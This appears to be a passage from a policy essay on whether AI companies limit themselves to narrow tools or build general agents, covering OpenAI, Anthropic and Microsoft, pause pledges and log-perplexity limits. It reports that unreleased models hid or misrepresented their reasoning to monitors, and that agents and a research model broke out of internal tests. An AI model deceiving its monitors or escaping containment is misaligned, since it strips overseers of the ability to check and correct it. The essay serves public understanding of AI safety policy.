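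A refusal of this kind leaves the ability in the model. With its safeguards off, Astra could take over a well-protected simulated network in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. A rogue employee or a thief who copied the model's weights could probably remove the refusals. The restriction also covers only one dangerous subject and doesn't limit the model's autonomy, since Dots runs on Astra. A law that limited cyber abilities in this way would reduce a serious danger from general agents but still allow companies to sell them.

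### Publishing the answers and keeping the model

The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October come closer to what supporters of tool AI want, because mathematicians received the results without access to the model that wrote them. A manuscript can't take actions, so the main risk to a reader is believing a false theorem. Many of the manuscripts include Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

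OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, answers to long-standing questions unexpectedly began to appear one after another in a thread on its internal messaging system. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes this in a post summarised by The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

A company could share results in other fields the same way, for example by publishing designs for batteries or vaccines and letting other people test them. But the company would choose the questions, so outsiders whose problems didn't interest it would get nothing. It is also hard to earn money this way. OpenAI gave the manuscripts away, which a company can afford as long as other income pays for its computers.

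OpenAI still built the general model. The company has to guard the model, and its employees could connect it to tools at any time. OpenAI therefore faces most of the risks of having a general agent, although the public gets much of the benefit of a tool.

### Microsoft's narrower ambition

Among the large companies, Microsoft has described the aim closest to the plan. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. He proposed systems that would far outperform people on particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or developing clean energy, but stay under human control. He was wary of a general system with unlimited autonomy.

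Microsoft's best-known step in this direction came before the announcement, in June 2025, when it presented a diagnostic system that solved 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Doctors averaged about 20% on a sample of the cases, though they could not consult colleagues, books or the internet. The system decided which questions to ask and which tests to order, but only in a simulation.

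The product that achieved this striking result had a narrow use but contained no narrow model. It was a scaffold that had general language models play several doctors on a panel, and it did best with OpenAI's o3. It therefore relied on the same kind of model that the plan would keep from acting by itself.

In April 2026, Microsoft AI released its own models for transcribing speech, generating voices and making images. These are narrower than a chatbot, but they are not the superhuman scientific systems that Suleyman described. Microsoft's stated aim shows that a rich company can find domain-specific systems attractive, but it has not had to choose between them and general agents, because it also sells agents based on other companies' general models.

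### The argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some employees want their companies to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

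People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Another idea was to keep the strongest models internal and sell products for specific fields such as science and mathematics.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But their account of monitoring matches OpenAI's public statements. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models improve.

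A company that sold customers only specialised products could still have a general agent break out during an internal test, as the research model did in July. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal models can also help design their successors. OpenAI says AI has already had meaningful input into the design of its latest models, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal. A company that stopped releasing models but used them for its own research might therefore reach dangerous systems sooner, with fewer outsiders able to see what it was doing.

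Only a decision to stop training would match the plan, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced one. OpenAI responded to the report by citing new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent delay in pretraining. The delay lasted six weeks, and Anthropic says it was unrelated to any security incident, according to TechCrunch as relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

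### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Requiring a pause only from a developer with a significant lead makes some sense, for the same reason that the plan is meant for a leader. But if two close rivals both adopt the rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both would prefer to. The promise is therefore weakest in a tight race, when people have the most reason to want it. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that the company will sometimes do more than its written rule requires, though nobody can hold it to that.

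InfoCom reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that rivals went ahead in October, when Meta released a frontier model that it says leads on long-running agent work and Google launched an agent for office tasks.

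Customers add to the pressure. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November, business users' weekly requests to the company's frontier models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while their requests to all its models grew only 1.4-fold. OpenAI has an interest in advertising this demand. The figures also include both chatbot questions and agents' work, so they show demand for capable models that tools might partly meet.

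The law may start to push developers toward withholding general agents. California has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the suit and OpenAI's agreement to let four outside evaluators into its laboratories). Aguirre wants liability to make dangerous systems expensive in this way. But OpenAI could reduce its legal exposure by containing its agents better, without giving any of them up.

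### The limits that OpenAI proposes

By December, OpenAI was asking for rules that would also bind its rivals. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes limits that no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base them partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test, and Pachocki expects new and possibly dangerous abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

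The measure has an advantage over Aguirre's cap on computing, which would become less restrictive as training became more efficient. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers the measure to computing for that reason.

But scores from different companies are hard to compare. Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If another company's model divided the same text into 1.3 times as many tokens and predicted it exactly as well as GPT-4, it would score 0.91 / 1.3 = 0.70 and would seem to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this, but outsiders still could not check OpenAI's scores,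 which are measured on its private code.

The more important weakness for the plan is that log-perplexity measures the pretrained model, not what developers build with it. Pachocki accepts that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Unless the "other measurements" he mentions capture these improvements, a developer could stay within the limit and keep making its agents more capable through reinforcement learning and better scaffolds. A chatbot that took no actions would face the same limit as an agent.

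About a week later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, InfoCom reports. This is close to Aguirre's argument, and surprising from a company racing to build such systems. Their remedy is milder than his, with common standards that would let companies keep developing more capable models without penalising the careful ones, and limits that would rise as safety techniques improved. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these rules.

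No leading developer has publicly given up general agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell agents or models meant to power them, and the pauses concerned how safely the companies could train and test such systems. No company explained its restraint by saying that tools already gave it most of what it wanted. OpenAI stopped training when its agents escaped. It resumed when it trusted its sandboxes more, even though it was making good money from chatbots and coding assistants the whole time.
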